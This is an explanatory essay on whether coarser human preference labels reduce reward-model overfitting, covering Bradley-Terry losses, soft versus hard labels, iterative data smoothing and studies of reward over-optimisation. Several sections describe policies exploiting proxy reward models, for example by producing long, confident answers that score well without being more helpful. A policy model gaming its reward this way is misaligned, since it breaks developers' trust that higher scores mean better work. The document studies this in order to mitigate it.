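# Does coarsening human preference labels reduce reward-model overfitting?

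## Reward models and the kinds of label people give them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Language model developers use it in place of human judges because training requires scores for far more responses than people could read. They collect a limited set of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use it to score the other responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

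*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's instructions. They then gather human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, responds to prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Most implementations subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the initial model.

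Leading companies still use human preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs given to workers on data platforms. Other developers use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, runs the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on prompts from an older preference dataset, without training on that dataset's human labels. Decisions about how to label one dataset can therefore affect language models whose developers never hired an annotator.

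### From comparisons to a score

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, which is one reason why annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. The reward model, however, has to score one response at a time. Developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption dating from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

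P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

To train the reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. They run both responses through it and compute a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

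loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. This loss is the cross-entropy between the annotator's label and the model's predicted probability p that A is better. It equals −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), where the target t is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. The target can also be a value between 0 and 1, called a soft label. For example, a developer can set t to 0.75 to express a three-in-four chance that people prefer A.

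*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It cautions that the Bradley-Terry formula is a convenient likelihood, not a claim that human values really are single numbers. The distinction between the model's inputs and its target matters more for the present question. The prompt and responses are the inputs, and the human judgement is the target the model learns to predict. The textbook argument for merging nearby values to reduce overfitting is about inputs, so applying it to preference labels requires further justification.

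### What an annotator can answer

Preference data can take forms other than a choice between two responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, mentions rankings of several responses, numerical ratings and written critiques. It says pairs are popular because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice. Most experiments on coarser labels use one of three formats.

A *pairwise choice* records which of two responses is better, with no tie allowed. It has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with n possible values carries at most log₂(n) bits.

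A *graded comparison* records which response is better and by how much. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which makes six grades, or declare that neither response was valid. Other scales include a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, with K grades in each direction and a middle value for responses that are about equal. With K = 3 there are seven options, so one answer can carry up to 2.8 bits.

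A *rating* scores a single response on a fixed scale without comparing it to anything. Lambert's example scale runs from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent", so each rating carries at most 2.3 bits. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports experiments on a scale from 1 to 10, which raises the maximum to 3.3 bits.

These are upper limits, which an answer reaches only if all the options are equally common and the annotator is perfectly reliable. Annotators are not perfectly reliable, and extra grades are useful only to the extent that people can use them consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, on a five-option scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They favoured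 the same side in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first rated "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better" (58.6%). The samples are small, but the researchers considered the gap serious enough to train and test their model only on the "much better" judgements, which left 291 pairs.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that comparisons don't record how strongly an evaluator prefers one option. In its example, behaviour A always seems worth 1 to the evaluator, while behaviour B seems worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, where the evaluator overlooks its merit. B averages 4 and A averages 1, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Ratings would show this difference, but the survey finds that they are harder for annotators to give, often poorly calibrated, and more likely to be inconsistent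 between annotators.

### Two meanings of "coarser"

Suppose a prompt has three responses whose true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. Also suppose that the annotator never makes a mistake, and that a 3-point rating divides the scale into equal thirds.

| Label format | Most that one answer can carry | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 1 bit | A better | A better |
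| 3-point rating | 1.6 bits | both rated 3 | A rated 3, C rated 1 |
| Graded comparison, 7 options | 2.8 bits | A slightly better | A much better |

Pairwise choices rank all three responses correctly, since B also beats C. But they don't show that A and B are close in quality and C is far behind, because responses with qualities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 would have produced the same choices. The 3-point rating shows that C is much worse but gives A and B the same score, so their order can't be recovered from the ratings alone. The graded comparison preserves the order and the approximate distances.

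"Coarser" can therefore mean two things. A rating scale is coarse when it gives responses of different quality the same value. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data with AI annotators, gives this as a reason for using comparisons, since language models that score responses one at a time often give similar responses identical scores. A pairwise choice is coarse because it gives a narrow win and a decisive one the same label. Both formats fit the definition of coarsening, which is to replace a set of values with a smaller set, but changing the format can reduce one kind of coarseness while adding the other. A team that replaces its 3-point rating with forced choices can now distinguish A from B but loses the evidence that C is far behind. Counting bits doesn't show which format is coarser either, because a rating can carry more bits than a choice and still fail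 to separate A from B.

Collecting many judgements of the same pair can recover some of the lost information about strength of preference. Annotators make mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes that they make more of them when two responses are close. If the hidden rewards were five times the qualities above (4.5, 4 and 1), people would choose A over B 62% of the time and A over C 97% of the time. With several hundred judgements of each pair, we could estimate the distances fairly well from these percentages. Preference datasets rarely have that many. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotators for each pair, which is too few to estimate such a percentage well. A reward model trained on winners alone must instead infer strength from how people judged similar pairs.

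### Overfitting and over-optimisation

A reward model overfits when it learns noise in its training labels, such as one annotator's mistake, and so predicts new comparisons less well. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training labels while it rises on comparisons held out for testing. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites earlier work in which this happened after one pass through the data, and Lambert reports that developers commonly stop after one pass for this reason.

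Over-optimisation happens in the next stage, when the policy trains against the finished reward model. The score keeps rising, but beyond some point the true quality of the responses falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

Overfitting is a gap between a reward model's performance on its training data and on new data, whereas over-optimisation is a gap between the model's score and the quality it was supposed to measure. More labels of the same kind can reduce overfitting, at least in principle. Zhu and colleagues restate the standard result that, if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the fitted rewards approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But if annotators reliably favour a confident tone over a correct answer, a larger dataset only makes the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly,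 and the policy will still exploit it. A change to the labels might therefore help with overfitting and do little about over-optimisation.

### Where the merging can happen

Developers can merge values at three points between the annotator and the policy. The first is when they choose which options to offer. If the annotator can pick only "A" or "B", the data won't record that they found A barely better, and no later processing can recover that judgment.

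Researchers can also collect labels on a fine scale and merge them afterwards. Lambert describes early RLHF work that collected comparisons on an 8-point scale and then reduced each one to a winner before training, which lowered the maximum information per label from 3 bits to 1. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues discard any pair that an annotator marked as having no valid response, keep the three answers that agree best, and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two steps. They then average the three and round to a whole number. Annotators choose from six grades, −3 to −1 and 1 to 3, but the rounded average can also be 0. Answers of 1, 1 and −1, for example, average one third and round to 0. Wang and colleagues leave pairs labelled 0 out of reward-model training, although in this example two of the three annotators preferred the second response.

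The last possibility is to merge the trained reward model's scores, treating nearby scores as a tie, and leave the labels unchanged. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose this because many reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. For a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one well-known reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year, Djokovic in the singles and Farah in the doubles. Because the merging happens after the reward model is trained, it can affect over-optimisation but cannot stop the reward model from overfitting.

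Coarser labels could help in two ways. A reward model might predict new comparisons better when annotators have fewer options, or when developers merge the grades afterwards. Either of these steps, or merging the finished model's scores, might also keep the policy's responses from getting worse while their scores go up.

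## Merging input values and merging target values in statistical learning

The best-known argument for coarsening data concerns the inputs of a learning algorithm. Machine-learning researchers usually call this technique discretisation, while researchers in granular computing, a field that studies data at different levels of resolution, call it value granulation.

Suppose a health club wants to predict new memberships from the outside temperature, recorded to several decimal places. Nobody expects a day at 80.7 °F to bring in more people than a day at 80.0 °F. If an algorithm finds a jump between those two temperatures, it is almost certainly due to chance. Grouping the temperatures into a few wide intervals prevents the algorithm from fitting that jump. Each interval also contains more days than any exact temperature did, so its average is more reliable.

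### The trade-off in numbers

Binned regression makes this argument exact. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the target be y = x + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. We have 1,000 observations, spread evenly over the range. We divide the range into bins of width h, and for any new x we predict the average y of the training points in its bin. The expected squared gap between the prediction and the true value is

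error = h²/12 + 1/(1000h)

The term h²/12 is the squared bias. All points in a bin get the same prediction, roughly the value at the bin's centre, so the prediction for a point at distance d from the centre is off by d. The average of d² across the bin is h²/12. The term 1/(1000h) is the variance, which measures how much the average of the bin's 1000h noisy observations varies from sample to sample.

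| Bins | Width h | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

With 100 bins, each average depends on ten points and overfits their noise. Merging down to ten bins removes about nine-tenths of the error. With two bins, the predictions hardly vary between samples but are badly wrong near the edges of each bin. The error is smallest at a bin width h of about 0.18, where h³ = 6/1000. With a million observations, the best width would be about 0.018, or 55 bins, so there is less reason to merge as data accumulate. Histograms behave similarly. *On optimal and data-based histograms* derives a bias that is, to a first approximation, the slope of the true density times the distance from the bin's centre.

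A straight line fitted to the same 1,000 points has an average error of 0.002, a quarter of what the best bins achieve, because it uses all the data for every prediction. Merging inputs therefore helps a learner that would otherwise estimate each small stretch of the range separately, but it only hurts one that already assumes the right shape. Medical statisticians have warned about the harm from merging inputs for decades. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei argue that splitting a predictor into "high" and "low" loses considerable statistical power, and that choosing the split by looking at the data causes serious bias. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* adds that treating different scores as equal introduces measurement error, which makes a predictor's effect look weaker than it is.

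### Naive Bayes and decision trees

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that estimates, for each input separately, how often each value occurs in each class, then multiplies these probabilities to find the most likely class. The estimates require enough data for each value, but if an input has many decimal places, most exact values occur once or never, so their frequencies are useless. The usual remedies are to assume that the values in each class follow a normal distribution, or to divide the range into intervals and count the cases in each.

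Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami (1995), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Discretization of Continuous Features*, compared the two and found that intervals gave a large average gain in accuracy. That doesn't isolate the effect on overfitting, because intervals also remove the need for an assumption that is often false. Yang and Webb (2009), in *Discretization for naive-Bayes learning*, give a theorem that addresses merging separately. If the inputs are independent of one another within each class, as naive Bayes assumes, and every exact value in an interval implies the same class probabilities as the whole interval, then the classifier produces the same probabilities as it would with the true distribution of every input. This is the temperature argument in precise form, since merging does no harm when the differences inside an interval are irrelevant to the target. When they are relevant, wide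 intervals add bias and narrow ones add variance.

*A Comparative Study of Discretization Methods for Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (Yang and Webb, 2002) tests that trade-off more directly, because every method it compares uses intervals. Yang and Webb repeatedly trained classifiers on two-thirds of each of 35 data sets, which ranged from 57 to 581,012 cases, and tested them on the remaining third. Ten intervals with equal numbers of cases gave a mean error of 19.9%. Letting the number of intervals grow with the square root of the number of cases reduced the error to 19.1%, and also requiring at least 30 cases per interval reduced it to 18.7%.

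The differences on individual data sets are much larger. On the Musk data set, with 6,598 cases, the square-root rule gave about 66 intervals and an error of 8.3%, against 19.2% with ten intervals. On a set of 990 vowel recordings, the rule gave about 26 intervals and an error of 43.0%, against 38.4% with ten. The 30-case minimum reduced the number of intervals to about 15 and the error to 39.2%. As in the binned regression, only the larger data set could support finer intervals.

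Decision trees are a harder test because their cut points are already learned from the data. The program C4.5, for example, builds a tree of questions such as "is the temperature at most 75?" Even so, Dougherty and colleagues found that dividing inputs into intervals beforehand significantly improved C4.5 on two data sets and significantly harmed it on none.

Quinlan, who developed C4.5, traced part of this to a flaw in the program in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* (1996). An input with N distinct values offers N − 1 possible thresholds, and the more thresholds the program tries, the more likely it is that one looks useful by chance. His correction subtracts a penalty of log₂(N − 1) bits, divided by the number of cases, from a threshold's apparent usefulness. On 20 data sets, it reduced errors by an average of 4% and made the trees 12% smaller. When he added twenty inputs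 of random noise to each data set, the corrected program's error was 10% lower than the old one's.

Intervals chosen in advance gave lower error than the corrected program on eight data sets and higher error on twelve. They tended to do more harm on larger data sets. On 214 samples of glass, they lowered the error from 32.5% to 28.4%, but on 20,000 images of letters they raised it from 12.0% to 21.1%. Quinlan's penalty controlled the same kind of overfitting without throwing away any values.

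A later survey, *Discretization* by Liu, Hussain and colleagues (2002), reports similarly mixed results from running C4.5 on 11 data sets with eight ways of choosing intervals. Only 29 of the 88 combinations had an error equal to or lower than that on the original values. The error averaged 14.36% on the original values, 14.33% with the best method and 18.99% with the worst, although merging generally made the decision trees smaller and training faster. In *MODL*, Boullé (2006) says that each interval should contain similar cases, but enough of them to generalise from. He proves that, under his Bayesian criterion, the best division never has two neighbouring intervals with a single case each.

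### Why the argument fails for targets

Suppose we merge values of y instead of x, by rounding each y to the nearest whole number. Every bin of x still contains the same number of points. A learner with 100 bins still has 100 averages to estimate, and it can fit all the functions it could fit before. So neither of the mechanisms that made merging inputs useful applies here.

Rounding changes only the noise. It adds an error spread roughly evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with variance 1/12, so the variance of each observation rises from 1 to about 1.08. The variance term in the formula becomes 1.08/(1000h), which raises the total error at every bin width.

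We lose more information if we merge y into two values, recording only whether it was above 0.5. We can still estimate the average in each bin from the share of points above the cut, provided we know that the noise is normal. With ten bins, the error is then about 0.017, more than 50% higher than the 0.011 for the original targets. Merging the input from 100 bins to ten, by contrast, removed most of the error.

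Preference labels are target values (y). Merging "slightly better", "better" and "much better" into a single "better" doesn't add examples of any prompt or make any two responses more alike. The reward model also has as many adjustable weights as before, so if it could memorise an annotator's mistaken "much better", it can still memorise a mistaken "better".

### How much information a merged target keeps

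Merging target values discards information, and we can calculate how much in a simple case. The average of n measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean close to 0 estimates that mean with variance 1/n. If we keep only the sign of each measurement, the share of positive signs has variance of about 1/(4n). This share rises by about 0.399 for each unit increase in the mean, because that is the height of the normal curve at its peak. Converting the share into an estimate of the mean therefore gives a variance of 0.25/(0.399² n), or about 1.57/n. The signs keep 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the mean, so 1,000 signs estimate it about as precisely as 637 of the original measurements.

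The psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated that splitting one of two correlated normal variables at its mean reduces statistical power as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and splitting both reduces it as much as discarding 60%.

These figures are for a cut in the middle of the distribution, where the signs keep the most information about the true mean. If the mean is one standard deviation from the cut, they keep 44% of the information, and at two standard deviations they keep 13%. A pairwise choice always cuts at a difference of zero, between "A is better" and "B is better". Under this model, it keeps 64% of the information about the difference between two nearly equal responses and much less when one response is clearly better.

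When two responses differ by two standard deviations, about 98% of annotators would choose the same one, so the merged labels look almost free of noise. On a finer scale, the same annotators would disagree, some saying "better" and others "much better". Merging removes this disagreement, but the merged labels barely distinguish a large difference from a very large one. Higher agreement after merging is therefore poor evidence that a reward model can learn more from the labels.

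Cox (1957) showed how to condense a normally distributed variable into a few groups while retaining as much information as possible. *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* (Eubank, 1982) shows that Cox's measure of loss is proportional to the variance within the groups. With the best cut points, two groups keep 64% of the variance, three keep 81%, four 88% and five 92%. For a normal variable, these are also the shares of information kept about the mean.

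The best groups are unequal in size; with three, the middle group should hold about 46% of the cases and each outer group 27%. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* likewise recommends larger central groups for normal data. The exact boundaries have little effect, since equal thirds still keep 79% of the information. The number of groups matters more. Eubank's results imply that, once there are many groups, doubling their number cuts the loss to about a quarter.

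Lambert describes early RLHF work that reduced ratings on an 8-point comparison scale to a winner before training. Eight well-placed groups keep about 97% of the information in a normally distributed measurement, and two keep 64%. If annotators' impressions were normally distributed and they used the scale perfectly, this merging would have discarded about a third of the information collected. Real annotators use scales less well, so the true loss was probably smaller.

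Medical trials have long merged targets in this way. *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* describes cancer trials that count a treatment as successful if a patient's tumours shrink by at least 30% in total diameter. Shrinkage of 29% is a failure, while 31% and 90% are equal successes. Snapinn and Jiang argue that such "responder" analyses can be much less efficient, and that they fail at their main purpose of showing that an effect is large enough to be clinically relevant.

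Non-normal measurements, a common justification for dichotomising, can be analysed in ways that keep much more information. The Mann–Whitney test compares two groups using only the order of their values, so changing the scale doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same. According to *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a discussion of dichotomised outcomes, the test has 3/π, about 95%, of the efficiency of the standard t-test when some transformation would make the data normal.

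Cost is a better reason to accept coarse data. *Quick powerful tests with grouped data* notes that grouping can be worthwhile if it makes each observation much cheaper. A pairwise choice that provides 64% as much information as a precise measurement is better value only if it costs less than 64% as much. Saving money can justify offering annotators fewer options, but not merging grades that have already been paid for.

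### When a coarser target can still help

All these calculations assume that the training loss suits the noise in the labels. A learner that correctly modeled how annotators produce their grades would gain nothing from merging the grades, because it could already weight each distinction by its reliability. Actual training losses are simpler, so merging "better" and "much better" can improve the result if the loss uses the difference between them as information about the responses, but that difference mostly reflects something else.

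Outliers are the easiest case to quantify. Suppose one measurement in twenty is careless and has a standard deviation of 10, while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The careless measurements raise the variance of the average from 1/n to 5.95/n. An estimate based on signs has a variance of only 1.72/n, because an extreme value counts no more than any other. Merging to two values therefore gives less than a third of the variance of a plain average. Capping extreme values would also limit the damage, while keeping the distinctions among ordinary ones. The benefit is probably smaller for graded comparisons, because their scales already limit how wrong a label can be, to six steps on a scale from −3 to 3.

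Annotators may also use the scale differently. One might rate two responses 5 and 4 where a stricter colleague rates them 3 and 2. If the training data compare ratings from different people, a difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality. Suppose that strictness varies between annotators with a variance of 1, and that the random noise in a single rating also has a variance of 1. The difference between two people's ratings then has a variance of 4. If the same person rates both responses, strictness cancels out and the variance is 2. Keeping only which response that person preferred is equivalent to a variance of about 3.1 when the responses are close in quality. The preference is thus a better label than the difference between two people's ratings, but a worse one than the difference between one person's ratings.

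That advantage disappears if annotators disagree about the size of a step on the scale. When one person's "much better" means the same as another's "slightly better", their labels may share only the direction of the preference. A developer with many labels from each annotator could estimate how each one uses the scale and correct for it. With only a few labels per person, merging the grades may be more practical.

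The last case is a learnable bias in the fine part of the label. For example, annotators might reliably choose the more accurate response, but say "much better" when it is also neatly formatted and "slightly better" when it isn't. A reward model trained on these grades would learn to reward formatting. Merging the grades so that the label records only the winner would remove that signal. Merging would not help if formatting also influenced which response the annotators chose, because the winners would carry the same bias.

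## How reward models overfit pairwise choices, and how over-optimisation follows

Reducing graded preferences to a choice of winner can also remove the limit on how far apart a reward model pushes two scores. Whether a limit exists depends on the training loss and its target.

### Why a hard label has no best gap

The gap g is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B. When an annotator chooses A, the target t is usually 1, which researchers call a hard label. The loss then falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice, the gap stops growing when the developer ends the run or when widening it would make predictions worse on other pairs.

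A soft label does have a best gap. The slope of the loss is σ(g) − t, so training widens the gap while the predicted probability is below the target and narrows it if the prediction overshoots. The best gap is where the two are equal:

g = ln(t / (1 − t))

| Target t | Best gap | Loss at the best gap | Loss at a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a tie) | 0 | 0.693 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 (ln 3) | 0.562 | 2.5 |
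| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 1 (a hard label) | none | approaches 0 | 0.00005 |

With soft labels, even a perfect fit leaves some loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which people compared short clips of video games, notes that the loss on pairs labelled "indifferent" can never fall below 0.693. A high training loss may therefore mean only that the data contain many ties.

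Suppose a developer turns "slightly better" into a target of 0.65 and "much better" into 0.95. The loss is then lowest at reward gaps of 0.62 and 2.94, which limits how far training pushes the rewards apart. Merging both grades into a hard label for the winner removes both limits. Merging them into a single soft label of 0.8 would keep a limit, at 1.39, so in this example the limit depends on the target rather than the number of grades. Keeping the grades doesn't guarantee a limit, since in ordinal regression the learned thresholds can grow without bound along with the rewards.

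*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes a reward model trained partly on soft labels. The second training stage used about 350,000 high-quality examples. Some labels reflected how strongly people preferred a response. The most trusted ties had a target of 0.5 and the most trusted pairs 0.999, so even for those pairs the best gap between the two responses' rewards was finite.

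Limiting every score gap in the same way seems to do little for accuracy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) included a baseline with label smoothing, which gives every winner the same target slightly below 1. They trained two language models of about 2 billion parameters on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. Smoothing changed accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source by at most 0.6 percentage points, and its effect on three other tests ranged from −3.4 to +2.8 points. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so these figures don't show whether smoothing improved the size of the gaps.

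### One comparison against a thousand

Hard labels carry less risk of overfitting when many people judge the same pair, because their disagreements limit the reward gap that best fits the labels. A single label sets no such limit. If A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the average target is 0.731 and the best-fitting gap is about 1.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 has a 73% chance of winning any of these comparisons. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between options 1 and 2. The single comparison gives an estimated gap between options 1 and 3 of plus infinity if option 1 wins and minus infinity if it loses. There is a 27% chance that it loses and the reward model scores option 3 infinitely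 far above option 1. A policy that simply maximises the score will then always choose option 3, whose true reward is 0.

Stopping training early keeps the reward gap finite, but the gap can still be far too large. If training stops when the gap is 10 in favour of option 3, the loss on the one training label is 0.00005, but the expected loss on new comparisons of options 1 and 3 is 7.3, compared with 0.58 under the true rewards. If option 1 had won instead, a gap of 10 in its favour would give an expected loss of 2.7. The reward model has overfitted in both cases, but it misleads the policy only in the first, where it scores the worse option higher.

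A soft label would reduce the damage without correcting the mistake. Suppose the annotator wrongly prefers option 3 to option 1, but the developer records this as a target of 0.6. The best-fitting reward gap is then 0.41, still in option 3's favour. Suppose also that the policy starts with equal chances for the three options and is trained with a penalty for moving away from them, set so that each option's final chance is proportional to e raised to its reward. The policy then chooses option 3 about 52% of the time and option 1 about 35%, slightly above its initial 33%. With a gap of 10, it would almost never choose option 1. Without the penalty, it would choose option 3 every time with either gap, because only the order of the scores would matter.

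The example also helps explain why developers often stop after one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if all rewards start equal, a single training step on the whole dataset moves each option's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 1 wins 731 and loses 269 of its comparisons with option 2, and loses its only comparison with option 3. The net totals are +461 for option 1, +1 for option 3 and −462 for option 2. Option 1 therefore leads by a wide margin after one step, and the misleading label from the single comparison erases that lead only with further training.

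### Replacing hard labels with the model's own predictions

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces every label with a weighted average of its old value and the reward model's current prediction. In their language-model experiments, they gave the prediction a weight of 0.7. If a label starts at 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which has a best gap of 0.94.

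The method relies on rewards updating faster for pairs that have been compared many times. Those rewards come close to their true values before the labels have changed much. If a pair has been compared only once, its rewards barely move at first, so the model keeps predicting about 0.5 and the label drifts towards a tie. The algorithm therefore largely ignores pairs with few comparisons.

The labels can also drift too far. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process can settle only where all rewards are equal and every label is 0.5, so its success depends on the two speeds and on when training stops. They also designed a version that can settle on the true rewards by giving less weight to pairs the model is unsure about, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and still overfitted.

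In simulations with 10 or 20 options and only 60 comparisons, ordinary training overfitted, while the test loss under iterative data smoothing fell until it levelled off. These simulations used only one random seed. The language-model test used prompts and responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with new labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes through the data under ordinary training, but not under iterative data smoothing. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained against the smoothed models kept improving.

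On a second dataset, of text summaries, the two methods differed little in loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed significantly in true reward. Small differences on held-out comparisons can therefore matter a great deal once a policy trains against the scores. The labels in these experiments contained the kind of random error that the method addresses, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias may also contribute to overfitting and over-optimisation. Their method does the opposite of coarsening, since it replaces two possible label values with a continuous range.

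### Many comparisons from one ranking

A reward model can also overfit because training repeats the same responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an example. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. That pass could update the model on the same response eight times, and the model already tended to overfit after seeing its data once.

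The 36 pairs also contain much less information than 36 separate judgements, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could carry 36. An annotator who ranks the worst response first gets eight pairs wrong, and training on shuffled pairs counts this one mistake as eight separate pieces of evidence.

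The researchers stopped the overfitting by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses, so that each ranking contributed to a single update. The reward model's accuracy and loss on held-out data improved considerably, and it needed to process each response only once. Lambert adds that averaging prevents prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, since a ranking of nine responses would otherwise count six times as much as a ranking of four. The labels did not change, so the overfitting in this case came from repetition and not from how coarse the labels were.

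More passes over the training data don't always reduce a reward model's accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF affects response length, trained some reward models for five passes and found no significant drop in accuracy on evaluation data. The gaps between the two responses' scores could still have grown without lowering accuracy, because a wrongly ranked pair counts as one error however wide the gap. The loss on that pair rises from 1.31 to 5.0 when the gap widens from one point to five.

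Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such growth in trained models. They used two datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons, and trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each. Every comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five, so they could measure how much more probability the model gave to the annotator's choice when it had trained on that comparison.

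The reward models did better on training comparisons in which people strongly preferred one response. Preference strength predicted performance much less well when the same comparisons were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise pairs they already rank correctly, because they can safely reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. In one dataset, the training objective used preference strength, which might have encouraged this. But the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the reward model had no direct access to preference strength.

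### Over-optimisation against a "gold" reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because researchers need a reliable estimate of quality at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

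They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the initial policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to responses. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

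best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The number α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy outweigh it. Both values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance to the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

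Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but proxies of every size were little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes instead of one didn't change the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

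The labels in this experiment were hard but correct, so annotator noise cannot explain the over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with public models and found over-optimisation both with correct labels and with 25% of them reversed. They then trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds and gave each response the lowest of its five scores. This removed the visible over-optimisation with best-of-n. Ensemble methods, including this one, raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. Because the five proxies shared their labels, taking the lowest score could only protect against errors that at least one of them avoided.

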